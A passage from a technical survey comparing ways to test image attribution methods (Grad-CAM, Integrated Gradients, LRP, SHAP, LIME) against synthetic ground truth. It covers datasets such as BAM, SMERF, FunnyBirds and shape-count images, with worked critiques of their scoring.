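Belsare and colleagues then used a mask of the target and reference objects to test methods made for networks that combine pictures and text. MultiViz had a mass fraction of about 0.44 for both networks. MultiSHAP scored 0.616 for the relational network and 0.689 for the shortcut network. They conclude that the methods fail to reveal the shortcut.

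The 0.689 counts less against MultiSHAP if it comes from the shortcut network's own scenes. All the red squares in those scenes are inside the mask, so even a perfect map of the shortcut would score highly. The stricter scenes are a clearer test because a correct map of the shortcut network must also highlight red squares outside the mask.

Their treatment of the remaining objects is also questionable. They call any attribution on these objects "verifiably unfaithful", arguing that altering them cannot change the answer, but turning a green square on the correct side red would change the count. Even if the correct answer stays the same, the network's score may change, and a relational network has to exclude the red squares on the wrong side. Their version of mass fraction uses absolute values, so it penalises a map that correctly shows such a square as evidence against a higher count.

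### Larger networks and language models

The CLEVR-XAI ranking may not hold for other network architectures. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that most methods rank similarly on convolutional networks and transformers. The exceptions were LRP, which was the best method on CLEVR-XAI, and the family that includes Grad-CAM, which was among the worst. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found more generally that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) used rank accuracy outside CLEVR-XAI to score five methods on 11 image models.

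Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in free text, raise a different problem because they may not need the picture. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) give the example "Is there a tennis racket?" Removing the area that a person had marked as the racket hardly lowered the model's confidence, because the text alone was enough. A mask of the racket would then be wrong as model ground truth, even though the answer was correct. *CLEVR* uses questions designed to avoid the biases that allow such guesses.

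Ky and colleagues therefore measure whether the highlighted parts of the picture and the text work together. Let $f(I,T)$ be the model's confidence given picture $I$ and text $T$, and let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the parts that a method ranks highest. One half of their measure is

$$f(I\setminus I_k,\, T\setminus T_k) - f(I\setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T\setminus T_k) + f(I,T),$$

averaged over different amounts removed. The other half adds parts to an empty input instead. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 at first and falls to 0.1 if either part is missing. The expression is then $0.1 - 0.1 - 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8$. If the text alone is enough, removing the picture's part changes nothing, and the result is $0.1 - 0.9 - 0.1 + 0.9 = 0$.

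Across three models and three datasets, a version of LRP for transformers did best. A statistical analysis that separated each method's effect from those of the models and datasets gave it a coefficient of 0.029, compared with 0.008 for two methods designed for vision-language models. This agrees with LRP's lead on CLEVR-XAI, although the measure uses no masks. However, a method that correctly shows the model relied on the text alone would also score about zero, so the measure is informative only when the model needs both the picture and the question.

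## Labels assigned to make a model use chosen objects

The masks in CLEVR-XAI follow from the question, but nothing in the training forces the network to use exactly the objects inside them. Several research groups instead choose which objects a network should use, assign labels that only those objects can predict, and then train the network on those labels. The labels make some objects useful to the network and others useless, rather than describing the picture, so two networks trained on different labels may need different parts of the same picture.

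### One picture with two labels

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a dataset made by cutting objects such as dogs and backpacks out of COCO photographs and pasting them at random positions into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. BAM combines ten object classes with ten scene classes and has 1,000 pictures for each pairing. Yang and Kim discarded scenes that already contained an object from any of the ten classes, to keep unlabelled objects of those classes out of the pictures.

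Each picture has one label for its object and one for its scene. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither label helps to predict the other. To check what each network had learned, they took away the object or replaced the scene with grey:

| Test pictures | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
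|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so each network depends on its own part of the picture and does slightly better without the other part. A good attribution method should therefore highlight the object much more for the object network than for the scene network.

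Yang and Kim do not know exactly how important the object is to either network, so they compare maps with each other instead of with a mask. They use three scores:

- **Model contrast score.** They scale each map to run from 0 to 1 and average it over the object's pixels. The score is the average for the object network minus the average for the scene network.
- **Input dependence rate.** This uses only the scene network. It is the share of pictures in which the object gets less attribution than the piece of scene it covers would get. Random regions score about 50%.
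- **Input independence rate.** They add a dog-shaped patch to a scene and adjust its pixels until the network's output hardly changes. The score is the share of pictures in which the attribution in that region changes by less than 10%.

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the methods that produce maps, and Guided Backprop's maps barely differed between the networks. Grad-CAM and Gradient did best on both rates, though Gradient had low contrast. The other methods gave the dog-shaped patch much more attribution than the scene beneath it in over 80% of pictures, although the patch had almost no effect on the output. Yang and Kim conclude that the best method depends on which property the user needs.

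Gradient's low contrast may partly reflect the scale of its maps. Suppose a noisy map averages 0.06 on the object for one network and 0.02 for the other, while a smooth map averages 0.60 and 0.40. The contrast is 0.04 for the noisy map and 0.20 for the smooth one, even though the noisy map's average is three times as high for the first network as for the second, and the smooth map's is only 1.5 times as high.

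The patch test has a different weakness. The adjustment keeps the network's output the same, but one part of the patch could raise a class score while another part lowers it by the same amount. Yang and Kim count only positive attribution, so a correct map could fail for highlighting the part that raises the score.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise BAM for comparing a method's maps across models instead of measuring how well the method does on a single model. This criticism applies to BAM's contrast score but not to its other two scores, which each use one model.

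### Removing the other evidence

Yang and Kim also tried to control how much a scene network relies on an object. They pasted dogs into every picture of one scene class, then two, and so on up to ten, and trained a network each time. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. The drop stayed between 14 and 21 points when up to six classes contained dogs and was at most 2 points with seven or more, so reliance on the dog changed abruptly rather than gradually.

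Even in the first case, the network recognised 78% of the bamboo forests without the dog. This supports the objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) that a network can always rely on the background alone if the background already predicts the label, however well the pasted object predicts it.

Their solution is to make the original picture a poor guide to the label. In a dataset with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content can then have an expected accuracy of at most

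$$\max(r,\, 1-r) .$$

With $r = 0.5$, each picture's new label is random, with both labels equally likely. A watermark, or another local change such as a blurred area, is then added to every picture with one of the two new labels. A network that reaches 95% accuracy on the 200 test pictures must be using the change, because the probability of reaching that accuracy by chance is below $10^{-43}$.

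Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way on photographs of similar bird species, and 70 of them exceeded 95%. Nearly all the attribution for those 70 networks should fall in the area the change affects, but none of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, did best. On average, it put 69% of its attribution in the right area when that area covered 40% of the picture.

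### A letter and two boxes

The watermark design makes a network depend on one feature. In SMERF, Kim and colleagues extend the idea to networks that must combine several objects, as in their example of a bat detector that relies on a hitter and a glove. Their pictures are 64 by 64 pixels with a black background. Each can contain up to three white objects, placed at random without overlapping: a letter ("A" or "B"), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4 pixels).

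The letter has three possible states, counting its absence, and each box has two. That gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ combinations, which Kim and colleagues call buckets. A rule assigns a label to each bucket, and they train a separate network for each of seven rules:

| When the answer is 1 | Buckets with a label |
|---|---|
| The large box is present | 12 |
| The letter is "B" | 8 |
| Both boxes are present | 12 |
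| With the small box: the large box is present too. Without it: the letter is "B" | 10 |
| With the large box: the small box is present too. Without it: the letter is "B" | 10 |
| With the small box: the letter is "B". Without it: the large box is present | 10 |
| With the large box: the letter is "B". Without it: the small box is present | 10 |

The answer is 0 in the other labelled buckets. Some buckets have no label because the rule needs a letter and the picture has none. The first two rules depend on one object, and Kim and colleagues call the other five complex.

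For each bucket, they list the objects that a map should highlight and those it should avoid. The rule "1 only if both boxes are present" gives these results:

| Objects in the picture | Answer | Highlight | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | None |
| Both boxes and "A" | 1 | Both boxes | Letter |
| Large box | 0 | None | None |
| Small box and "B" | 0 | None | Letter |
| "A" | 0 | None | Letter |
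| Nothing | 0 | None | None |

A box on its own appears in neither column. It meets half of the condition, so a network that uses the rule may well respond to it, but the answer is 0 because the other box is missing.

After training, Kim and colleagues test each network on new pictures from every bucket. Many buckets differ by only one object, so comparing their results shows whether the network uses that object. If removing the small box changes the answer, the network must be using it. A letter that can be added without changing the answer did not decide it.

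For the both-boxes rule, accuracy was 100% in ten buckets, 96.8% with both boxes and an "A", and 97.6% with both boxes and a "B". The lowest accuracy for any bucket under any rule was 90%. Testing every bucket gives much stronger evidence than measuring overall accuracy, which could be high even if the network failed completely on one combination. However, adding a letter to two boxes turned about 3% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the letter still had some effect on this network.

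### How the methods scored

Kim and colleagues tested ten well-known methods, or 15 when they counted variants separately. To calculate IoU, they blur the map and keep its $K$ highest pixels, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the objects to highlight. The two regions in the formula then have the same size. If a fraction $r$ of the selected pixels lies on the right objects,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{r}{2 - r} .$$

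Their pass mark of 0.5 therefore requires two thirds of the selected pixels to be correct. They also calculate the mass fraction twice, once for the objects to highlight and once for those to avoid.

| | Rules on one object | Rules on several objects |
|---|---|---|
| Average IoU | Above 0.5 for most methods | Below 0.5 for every method |
| Average mass fraction on the right objects | Above 0.5 for most methods | Just above 0.5 for Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, lower for the rest |
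| Passed in every bucket that mixes relevant and irrelevant objects | One version of DeepLIFT, for both rules | One version of LRP, for the both-boxes rule only |

DeepLIFT passes back the difference between the network's outputs for the picture and for a baseline picture. Gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backprop did poorly even when the rule depended on one object. Grad-CAM did reasonably well on one-object rules but dropped sharply on the others.

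A map can pass without finding every relevant object. The large box has 100 pixels and the small one has 16. If a map highlights the large box and misses the small one completely, its selected region contains the 100 correct pixels and 16 wrong ones. Its IoU for the both-boxes rule is $100/132 = 0.76$, well above the pass mark, and its mass fraction can be 1. Scoring each box separately would show that the map missed the small one.

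The fraction of attribution mass on the right objects also fell as pictures contained more objects, even when the extra objects were irrelevant to the rule. IoU hardly changed, because it excludes attribution too weak to enter the top $K$ pixels.

Part of the decline follows from the black background. With its usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels no attribution, much as a grey baseline kept attribution off the grey surface in CLEVR-XAI. If a picture shows only the large box, all of the attribution must fall on the box, whatever the network does. The method can highlight the wrong object only when a letter is added. Only the buckets with irrelevant objects therefore test whether such methods pick out the right object, and averages that include single-object pictures overstate how well they perform.

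In one rule, the large box determines whether the network should use the small box or the letter. When an image contains a large box and a "B", the answer is 0 because the small box is missing, and a map should highlight the large box. Most methods put more attribution on the letter, and 13 of the 15 had their lowest score for this rule on these images. When the small box and a letter were present without the large box, the letter did decide the answer, so highlighting it was correct and most methods passed.

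This matters to a user who does not know the rule. Kim and colleagues compare maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, for the seven networks. All of the maps highlight nearly every object. In one picture, the large box looks most important even for the network that uses only the letter.

### Larger networks and natural backgrounds

SMERF's main networks are small. Those for one-object rules have three convolutional layers, while those for complex rules have four, because smaller networks could not learn the complex rules well enough. Each layer halves the width of the grid, so the last grid is at most 8 cells wide for one-object rules and 4 for complex rules. A Grad-CAM cell covers at least 8 by 8 pixels for one-object rules and at least 16 by 16 for complex rules, much more than the whole large box. The coarser grid may therefore explain part of Grad-CAM's sharp drop.

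This cannot explain the whole pattern. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with AlexNet and VGG16, and every method they could rerun scored lower on complex rules, both on average and in its worst bucket. They also trained networks to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. With these networks, Gradient and SmoothGrad scored higher on the one-object rules than before, but all methods still did worse on the complex ones.

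For a more natural test, they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums and kept the letter, boxes and rules. Scores fell further, and every method's worst bucket had a mass fraction far below 0.5, even when the rule depended on one object. The drop is unsurprising for Integrated Gradients, which no longer automatically assigns zero to the background. The large box covers only 2.4% of the picture, so even faint attribution across the stadium can outweigh the attribution inside it.

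The networks were also less accurate on these pictures. Two of them, including the one for the both-boxes rule, were 93% accurate overall. If the twelve buckets are equally common, a network could score 93% with 100% accuracy in eleven buckets and only 16% in the twelfth. Accuracy for each bucket would show whether the network still followed the rule in all twelve.

Kim and colleagues regard the scores on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit on the methods' scores in realistic pictures. The stadium results support this for the same letter and boxes, but they do not show that photographs of real objects would be harder. A method might locate a dog more easily than a plain white box, which has no texture or distinctive parts.

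### When the evidence is a missing object

If a picture contains only a large box, the both-boxes network outputs 0 because the small box is missing, and no pixel shows a missing box. Kim and colleagues do not calculate the score for relevant objects when a picture contains none. For the both-boxes network, this excludes nine of the twelve buckets, so the main score covers only pictures where the output is 1.

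Zhou and colleagues can test whether a map highlights the absence of a feature because they know the location of the changes they make to the pictures. In their example, every picture in one class has a watermark at the top, and every picture in the other has one at the bottom. A network might check only the top edge and choose the second class whenever that edge is blank. A map explaining that choice should highlight the blank top edge. They therefore count every area where a watermark could appear as correct, and they criticise BAM's test for leaving out the possibility that a network relies on absence.

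In their experiments, the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They suggest that the network responds to a watermark and gives a default answer when there is none. Perturbation methods have another problem. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark but cannot add a missing one. Zhou and colleagues' wider mask would not help with SMERF, whose boxes can appear anywhere, because the mask would have to cover almost the whole picture.

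A missing feature is easier to locate when each feature has its own input. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on small tasks that each isolate one type of behaviour. One task is a logical AND, where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and the output is true only if every input is true. If one input is false, the reference explanation credits the negative answer entirely to that input. SMERF has no way to draw this explanation for a missing box.

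Another of their tests shows how easily a reference can omit such evidence. It covers inputs whose zero value is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0. They state that a method should ideally give this input a non-zero attribution. But their published reference is the change in output when the input is set to 0, which is always zero for an input that is already 0. A method that gives a heart rate of 0 no attribution is therefore scored as fully correct on that input. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 does this, and its error on the test was 0.000.

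### What a verified rule leaves open

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that a network can answer perfectly without using the features its designers intended. They trained one on pictures with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy while ignoring the central objects. They also point out that a network may recognise a square by its corners alone.

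SMERF's checks address the first part of this objection better than the second. A network that ignored the small box would fail in some buckets, because the pictures cover every combination. But the checks compare whole objects, so they cannot show which pixels of a box the network uses. A correct map might highlight only part of a box and get a low IoU, as with the shapes on Waldo scenes.

A rule does not always determine which objects matter. For example, one rule uses the large box when the small box is present and the letter when it is not. Under this rule, the answer for a picture with a small box and an "A" is 0. According to SMERF's list, the map should highlight the small box and avoid the letter. But removing either object would leave the answer at 0, so the answer gives no reason to prefer the box.

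The list assumes that the network first looks for the small box and then decides what to check next, although a network could reach the same answers by checking in a different order. Lee and colleagues wrote software that can build a network for any logical formula, but it supplies no reference explanations for formulas in general because they found it hard to define a suitable baseline. SMERF's conditional rules are such formulas, so some of the failures on these rules may reflect doubtful reference explanations.

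This does not excuse the failure with the large box and the "B". Removing the box would leave the "B" alone and change the answer from 0 to 1, while removing the letter would not change the answer. By both the list and the rule, the box is decisive, yet most methods favoured the letter. That result could be defended only if the network first counts the "B" as evidence for 1 and then uses the box to cancel it. A signed map could show this by marking the letter as evidence against the answer.

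In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. The pictures contain several patches of different colours, and the task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels. The network detects each colour and counts its pixels, so every pixel of a patch matters equally, including those in the middle. Each colour is also a class, so after the softmax step, the pixels that support one answer count against the others. A correct map must therefore change with the target class.

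They summarise each map by an F1 score, which combines the share of attribution on the right pixels with how fully the map covers them, and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion both failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline matched the dark grey background, which was only 20 brightness levels out of 255 lighter. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often marked evidence for a colour as evidence against it, or vice versa.

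Knowing a network's weights removes the doubt about which pixels it uses, but a network designed to count pixels may behave differently from one that learned from examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the test only as a way to identify bad methods. On the AND task in XAI-Units, Integrated Gradients had no error on the hand-built network but a mean squared error of 0.044 on a trained one, even though the trained network's outputs were almost perfect. The two networks give nearly the same output for every valid input, but Integrated Gradients also depends on how they behave on intermediate inputs, which never occur in the data.

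### Shapes on textured backgrounds

XAI-Units also includes a picture test with trained networks. Lee and colleagues paste a geometric shape or a dinosaur onto a textured background. In the balanced version, every shape appears equally often with every background and colour. In the imbalanced version, certain shapes appear more often with certain backgrounds, so the background becomes a shortcut. The mask covers the pasted object and a three-pixel border, to include edges that the network needs. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs and the range of average mass fractions for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient, using absolute values.

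| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Share of attribution inside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, balanced | 86.2% | 0.944–0.955 |
| Convolutional, imbalanced | 92.5% | 0.497–0.531 |
| Vision transformer, balanced | 81.8% | 0.675–0.708 |
| Vision transformer, imbalanced | 95.8% | 0.491–0.575 |

The lower shares on the imbalanced pictures probably show that the methods worked. Lee and colleagues conclude that these networks learned to rely on the background. If so, a correct map should highlight the background. The three methods also responded similarly for the convolutional network, whose accuracy rose when the shortcut was available.

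The transformer's result on balanced pictures is harder to interpret. About 30% of the attribution fell outside the object, although the background carried no information about the class. Lee and colleagues suggest that a transformer can attend to any part of the picture and has no built-in preference for nearby pixels. The network may therefore have used the background, which would fit its lower accuracy, or the methods may have attributed its output to the wrong pixels. Yang and Kim's check would help distinguish these explanations. A tester could keep the shape, replace the background with grey and see whether the network's scores change.

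## Ground truth measured by removing objects

A tester who can remove one object from a picture without changing the rest can test directly whether a network used that object, instead of inferring it from labels or accuracy. The tester runs the network on both pictures, and the drop in output is the object's importance, as in the formula for model ground truth. Suppose a scene with a dog, a bicycle and a cat gets a score of 9 for "dog". The score is 2 without the dog, 8.5 without the bicycle and 10 without the cat, so their importances are 7, 0.5 and −1.

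Unlike a mask, these numbers have a size and a sign. A good map for "dog" gives most of the attribution to the dog and a little to the bicycle, and marks the cat as evidence against the answer. To check this, the tester adds up the attribution inside each object's outline and compares the totals with the measured importances.

### Why rendered pictures allow clean removal

A photograph does not record what was behind the dog, so removing the dog leaves a gap to fill. A black patch can itself affect the tested model's answer, as the tests with blacked-out segments showed. A generative model can produce a more natural filling, but the filling is a guess and may add new evidence. Rendering software stores the whole scene, so it can redraw the scene without the dog or its shadow and show the wall behind.

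Clean drawing solves only part of the problem, because a network may still react oddly to a type of scene it has never seen. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) address both difficulties in *FunnyBirds*. They render cartoon birds by attaching a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings to the same plain body. The 4 beaks, 3 types of eyes, 4 types of feet, 9 tails and 6 types of wings allow 2,592 combinations, from which they chose 50 at random as species. Viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary at random. A human expert named the species correctly in 97.4% of the 500 test pictures.

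Half of the 50,000 training pictures had between zero and five parts removed, so training includes birds without beaks. A bird with missing parts may fit several species, so training treated every species with all the remaining parts as equally correct. The test applies only to networks trained this way, not to a classifier already trained on photographs.

### Three scores for a map

Hesse and colleagues score each attribution method on three properties.

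**Completeness** is tested on a list of important parts, those that hold more than a set share of the attribution. The list should include enough parts to identify the species. The network's prediction should stay the same when only the listed parts are kept and change when they are removed. The score also drops if the list includes parts or background objects whose removal reduces the class score by less than 5%. The threshold for the list is the one that best balances these checks, which somewhat inflates every method's score.

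**Correctness** compares the attribution in each part with the part's measured importance. If $\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the two, the score is

$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2},$$

so 0.5 means no relation and 1 means the same order in every picture.

**Contrastivity** tests whether the map changes with the target class. For each bird, Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share exactly two parts with it, with no part in both pairs. One species might share the bird's beak and tail, and the other its feet and wings. The map for the first species should then give more attribution to the beak and tail than the map for the second does, and the second map should give more to the feet and wings than the first. Random maps score about 0.5, and a map that never changes scores 0.

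They use only pictures in which removal confirms that the two species' scores depend on different parts. This answers the objection that a network may not separate the evidence for its classes.

### Results on the birds

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. These are some of the results:

| Method and network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
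|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet (built-in explanation) | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM, vision transformer | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients, VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients, vision transformer | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
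| RISE, vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| LRP for transformers, vision transformer | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Grad-CAM's mean score drops from 0.86 to 0.66 when the network changes, while Integrated Gradients stays between 0.81 and 0.85. In repeat training runs with two of the methods, the mean score varied by at most 0.039, so Grad-CAM's drop is probably real, but the gap between 0.85 and 0.86 means little. LIME averaged about 0.3, but only because Hesse and colleagues used a version that marks each pixel as important or unimportant. They gave it zero for correctness and contrastivity, which require graded values.

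The sign of the attribution also matters. Replacing the values from Integrated Gradients with absolute values lowered contrastivity on all three networks, from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about sign with ImageNet models, using a deletion test designed to keep the altered photographs similar to the network's training images. It ranked 23 attribution methods and found that models with built-in explanations did much better than standard ones.

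Correctness was the weakest property overall. The best score, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 scored 0.59, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.18. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may find the important regions without ranking them reliably, or that an attribution map may be too simple a description of the network.

The reference ranking may also be part of the problem. The 50 species are a small sample of the possible combinations of parts, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. If the species were drawn at random, the tail and wings alone would identify about 40% of them. When a network can recognise a bird from several different sets of parts, its output may hardly change when one part is removed, and the measured importances are then a poor guide to which parts it used. The completeness score allows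 for this by accepting any sufficient set of parts, but the correctness score does not, because it removes one part at a time.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, which the real network may not do. BagNet comes close, because it scores small patches separately and then combines the results, and this may help explain why it came first. Domeniconi and colleagues used the mean FunnyBirds score to judge other evaluation scores, so their comparison partly depends on the same assumption.

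### From parts to objects

Every FunnyBirds picture shows one bird, so the results do not measure how well a method separates a dog from a bicycle. The procedure also works for several objects, because the formula does not require the components to belong to the same body. A designer could render scenes with several objects, include some scenes with missing objects in the training set, and measure each object's effect on each class score. The contrastivity test would then use whole objects instead of pairs of parts. It would keep a scene with a dog and a bicycle only if removing the dog lowers the score for "dog" more than removing the bicycle does, and the reverse for "bicycle".

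Separate objects would be easier to remove than a bird's parts, but they can hide one another. Removing a dog may reveal a ball behind it. The measured change in the network's output then combines the effects of removing the dog and revealing the ball, even if the rendering is perfect.

### Labels computed from counts

A designer can also fix the attribution amounts in advance by calculating the label from the picture's contents. In an earlier task by Mamalakis and colleagues, the label depended on whether circles or squares covered more area. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) explain in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* that this design fixes only the sign of the attribution, which is positive on circles and negative on squares when the answer is "circles".

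Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, also specify the size. Their pictures contain up to two circles, two squares and two crosses, placed at random without overlapping. In the simplest version, the label is a weighted sum of the counts $g_i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$F = 0.55\,g_1 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.18\,g_3 .$$

They train a network to predict $F$ and use the weights in $F$ as the importance of each type of shape. A map should therefore give a shape of the first type about twice as much attribution as one of the second type.

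To check that a trained network follows the formula, they ran a modified LIME that can hide every combination of the shapes, at most $2^6 = 64$. They compared its maps with the weights using the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving attribution around, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was below 0.09 for every trained network. This LIME was given the shapes' locations, so the check amounts to removing the shapes in all combinations and seeing whether the outputs fit the weights, which avoids the apparent circularity of using an attribution method to validate a reference for attribution methods.

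Fixed weights can still differ from the measured importance. In another version of the label, each count enters through a sine curve, so the first type of shape, say circles, contributes $0.55\sin(\pi g_1/2)$. If two circles give $g_1 = 1$, they contribute 0.55, and one circle contributes 0.39. Removing one of two circles therefore lowers the label by 0.16, while removing the only circle lowers it by 0.39, even though the weight is 0.55 in both pictures. In their 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise criticise the earlier design for describing importance in general instead of in each picture.

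The group then put the same shapes on textured backgrounds and compared thirteen methods. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover report that methods working backwards through the network did best, except for SmoothGrad. With 5,640 different textures, the earth mover's distance was 0.019 for Guided Backprop and 0.022 for LRP, compared with 0.256 for Grad-CAM and 0.394 for LIME with default settings. No map matched the reference closely. Guided Backprop had the best overlap score, 0.245, where 1 is perfect.

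RISE improved greatly when the backgrounds varied, with its distance falling from 0.823 when every picture had the same wood texture to 0.302 with varied textures. The researchers suspect that a network trained on many backgrounds learns to ignore them, so hiding pixels disturbs it less. This explanation is consistent with the reason for training on birds with missing parts.

They also blame the poor results of perturbation methods on the methods' purpose, arguing that an explanation should show what produced an output, not how to change it. This argument is hard to reconcile with the 2026 framework, which defines the correct explanation as the change caused by removing an object.

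### Removing parts of a silhouette

The 2026 framework extends the FunnyBirds procedure to black-and-white images, time series and tables of numbers. For the images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned each bird into a silhouette, with pixels set to 1 for the bird and 0 for the background. Some species that differed only in colour became identical, so the researchers kept 47 of the 50. They removed a part by setting its pixels to 0.

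Setting pixels to 0 cleanly removes a foot that sticks out from the body. An eye lies inside the outline of the head, so it is invisible in a silhouette, and removing it as described would cut a hole in the head. A bird rendered without an eye would have an unbroken head. Removing a part from a synthetic picture therefore avoids artefacts only if the result matches how the scene would look without that part.

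The network for the silhouettes had an F1 score of 0.89, a combined measure of precision and recall. The importances describe whatever the network does, so its errors are not the weakness they would be in a design that infers the network's reasoning from its accuracy.

The study covers nine methods in total, six of them on images. These are the image results:

| Method | Similarity (1 is best) | AUC (0.5 is chance) | KL divergence (0 is best) |
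|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

Similarity is the overlap between the map and the reference, $\sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$, where $e_j$ is the attribution and $g_j$ the measured importance. AUC measures how well the map separates relevant places from random ones, and the KL divergence measures the information lost when the map is used to approximate the reference.

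LIME ranks last on similarity and first on the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its high AUC to the algorithm that divides the picture into patches for LIME and KernelSHAP, because it separates the bird from the background. LIME therefore finds the bird, but its low similarity indicates that it does not distribute importance correctly among the parts.

The similarity scores for the top three methods also vary widely between pictures. DeepLIFT's scores have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.429. The largest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean is 0.485, so many individual maps must have scored near 0 or near 1.

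The best method changed with the type of data. RISE had the highest similarity for time series, at 0.522, and Gradient for tables, at 0.980. The choice of intervention can decide which method scores highest, and it largely explains the result for tables. Each value was lowered by one hundredth of its range, rather than removed, and the change in the output was recorded. A gradient measures almost the same thing. Integrated Gradients, which measures the change all the way from zero, scored 0.642.

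### Two cats

Even a perfect removal can give a puzzling result when a picture contains several objects. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a picture contains any cat and 0 otherwise, and the picture shows two cats. Removing either cat leaves the other, so the output stays at 1 and each cat's importance is 0. The two importances add up to 0, even though removing both cats changes the output from 1 to 0.

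Suppose the model outputs 1 only if both cats are present, as in the SMERF rule that requires both boxes. Removing either cat changes the output from 1 to 0, so each has an importance of 1. The total is 2, twice the output to be explained.

Such cases occur in the counting datasets. One of the labels is 1 when $g_1 - 0.5\,g_2 \ge 0$. If the first type of shape is a circle and the second a square, a picture with two circles and one square is labelled 1. It keeps this label if we remove either circle, but not if we remove both. A picture with circles and no squares is labelled 1 even after we remove every shape, because an empty picture gets the same label. An importance of 0 is then a fair description of the shapes together as well as of each one alone. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that LIME agreed least with the fixed weights on pictures where hiding every object changed nothing.

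Measuring the change in the raw score instead of the probability sometimes keeps duplicate objects from looking unimportant. Suppose the raw score for "cat" is −3 without cats and each cat adds 6. With a sigmoid output, the probability is 0.9999 with two cats and 0.953 with one, so removing either cat lowers it by only 0.047. Removing either cat lowers the raw score by 6, and the two contributions add up to the full change from −3 to 9. This works because the network adds up the evidence from each cat. If it used only the strongest evidence, removing one of two equally strong cats would leave the raw score unchanged too.

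### Sharing the credit

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to study, and how to summarise the results. Rendering the scene without an object settles the first choice. With two cats, we still have to choose how to summarise the results, because the four possible pictures (both cats, left only, right only and neither) contain more information than one number per cat can express.

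One way to summarize an object's effect is to remove it from the full picture. Another is to add it to an empty picture, which gives each cat 1 when either cat is enough and 0 when both are necessary. Removal gives each cat 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over all such comparisons. Let $D$ be the set of $d$ objects and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the objects in $S$ are present. Object $i$ receives

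$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

An object's Shapley value is its average effect on the model's output when the objects are added one by one, taken over every possible order. With two cats there are two orders. If either cat alone is enough to change the output from 0 to 1, the first cat added changes it by 1 and the second by 0. If the model needs both cats, the first changes the output by 0 and the second by 1. Each cat is first in one order and second in the other, so its value is one half in both cases.

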